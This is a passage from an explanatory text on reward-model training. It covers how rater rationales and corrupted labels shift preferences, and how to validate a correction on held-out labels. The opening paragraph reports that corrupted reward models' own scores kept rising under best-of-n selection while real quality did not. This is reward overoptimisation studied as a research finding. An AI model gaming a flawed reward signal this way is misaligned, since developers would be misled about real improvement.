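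Wu also used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement over a random choice was 0.335 reward units with no corruption and about zero at 50% corruption. But every corrupted model's own scores rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. The comparison somewhat favors the uncorrupted model, because the judge was trained on the same labels.

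The errors Wu added were artificial, so unlike a rationale effect, they didn't favor particular kinds of response. The test labels had none of these errors. But if a team's test labels come from raters who gave reasons, accuracy may not fall, because the training and test labels share a shift.

### Checking the correction on new labels

The team should keep some no-rationale labels out of the correction and use them only to test it. Kern and colleagues similarly tested models trained on each labeling form against held-out labels from every form. The team would test three reward models on the held-out labels: one trained on the original labels, one on the corrected data, and one on the calibration labels alone. If the third model does best, the original labels aren't worth correcting.

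Accuracy over all the held-out pairs may hardly change, because the correction changes which response wins only where features conflict. On pairs like the tenant's, a model that favors the warmer response will match 62% of labels given without reasons, and a model that favors the less warm one will match 38%. About 130 labels on such pairs are enough to detect that difference reliably. If only a tenth of the dataset's pairs are of this kind, a random test set would need 1,300 labels, so drawing extra pairs of this kind reduces the number of labels needed.

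The team should also compare the predicted shares with the actual ones. If a model predicts 95% for a response that wins 62% of the time, it picks the right winner but is badly overconfident. The average loss on the held-out labels would show this. For the tenant's pair, the loss is 0.66 if the model predicts 62%, 0.69 if it predicts 50%, and 0.78 if it predicts 38%.

### When correction removes an improvement

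A correction can pass all these tests and still make the dataset worse, because the tests treat labels given without reasons as the standard. In the second version of the tenant example, raters who didn't have to give reasons skimmed and missed most of B's factual advantage. If the goal is to measure raters' considered judgment, and 30% should prefer A, then correcting A's share from 38% to 62% raises the error from 8 points to 32. The corrected model would still match the held-out labels very well, since those labels also come from raters who skimmed.

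The team can avoid this by choosing a calibration sample whose labels measure the target. If the target is considered judgment, it could pay experts to check the facts in 1,000 pairs before choosing. If the target is later satisfaction, it could use ratings from users who have acted on the responses. The team can subtract the measured shift in the same way with expert labels, although each one will take longer than the two minutes assumed for a plain label. User ratings are harder to use because each user sees only one response, so the team would have to compare average ratings instead of individual labels.

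The team can also keep part of the rationale effect. In the first version of the example, suppose pairs with known errors show that the extra weight on facts helped, but users' later ratings show that they missed the warmth. The team can then keep the new weight on facts and restore the old weight on warmth. Both weights would be 1.0, and the tenant's two responses would tie, a result neither group of raters produced.
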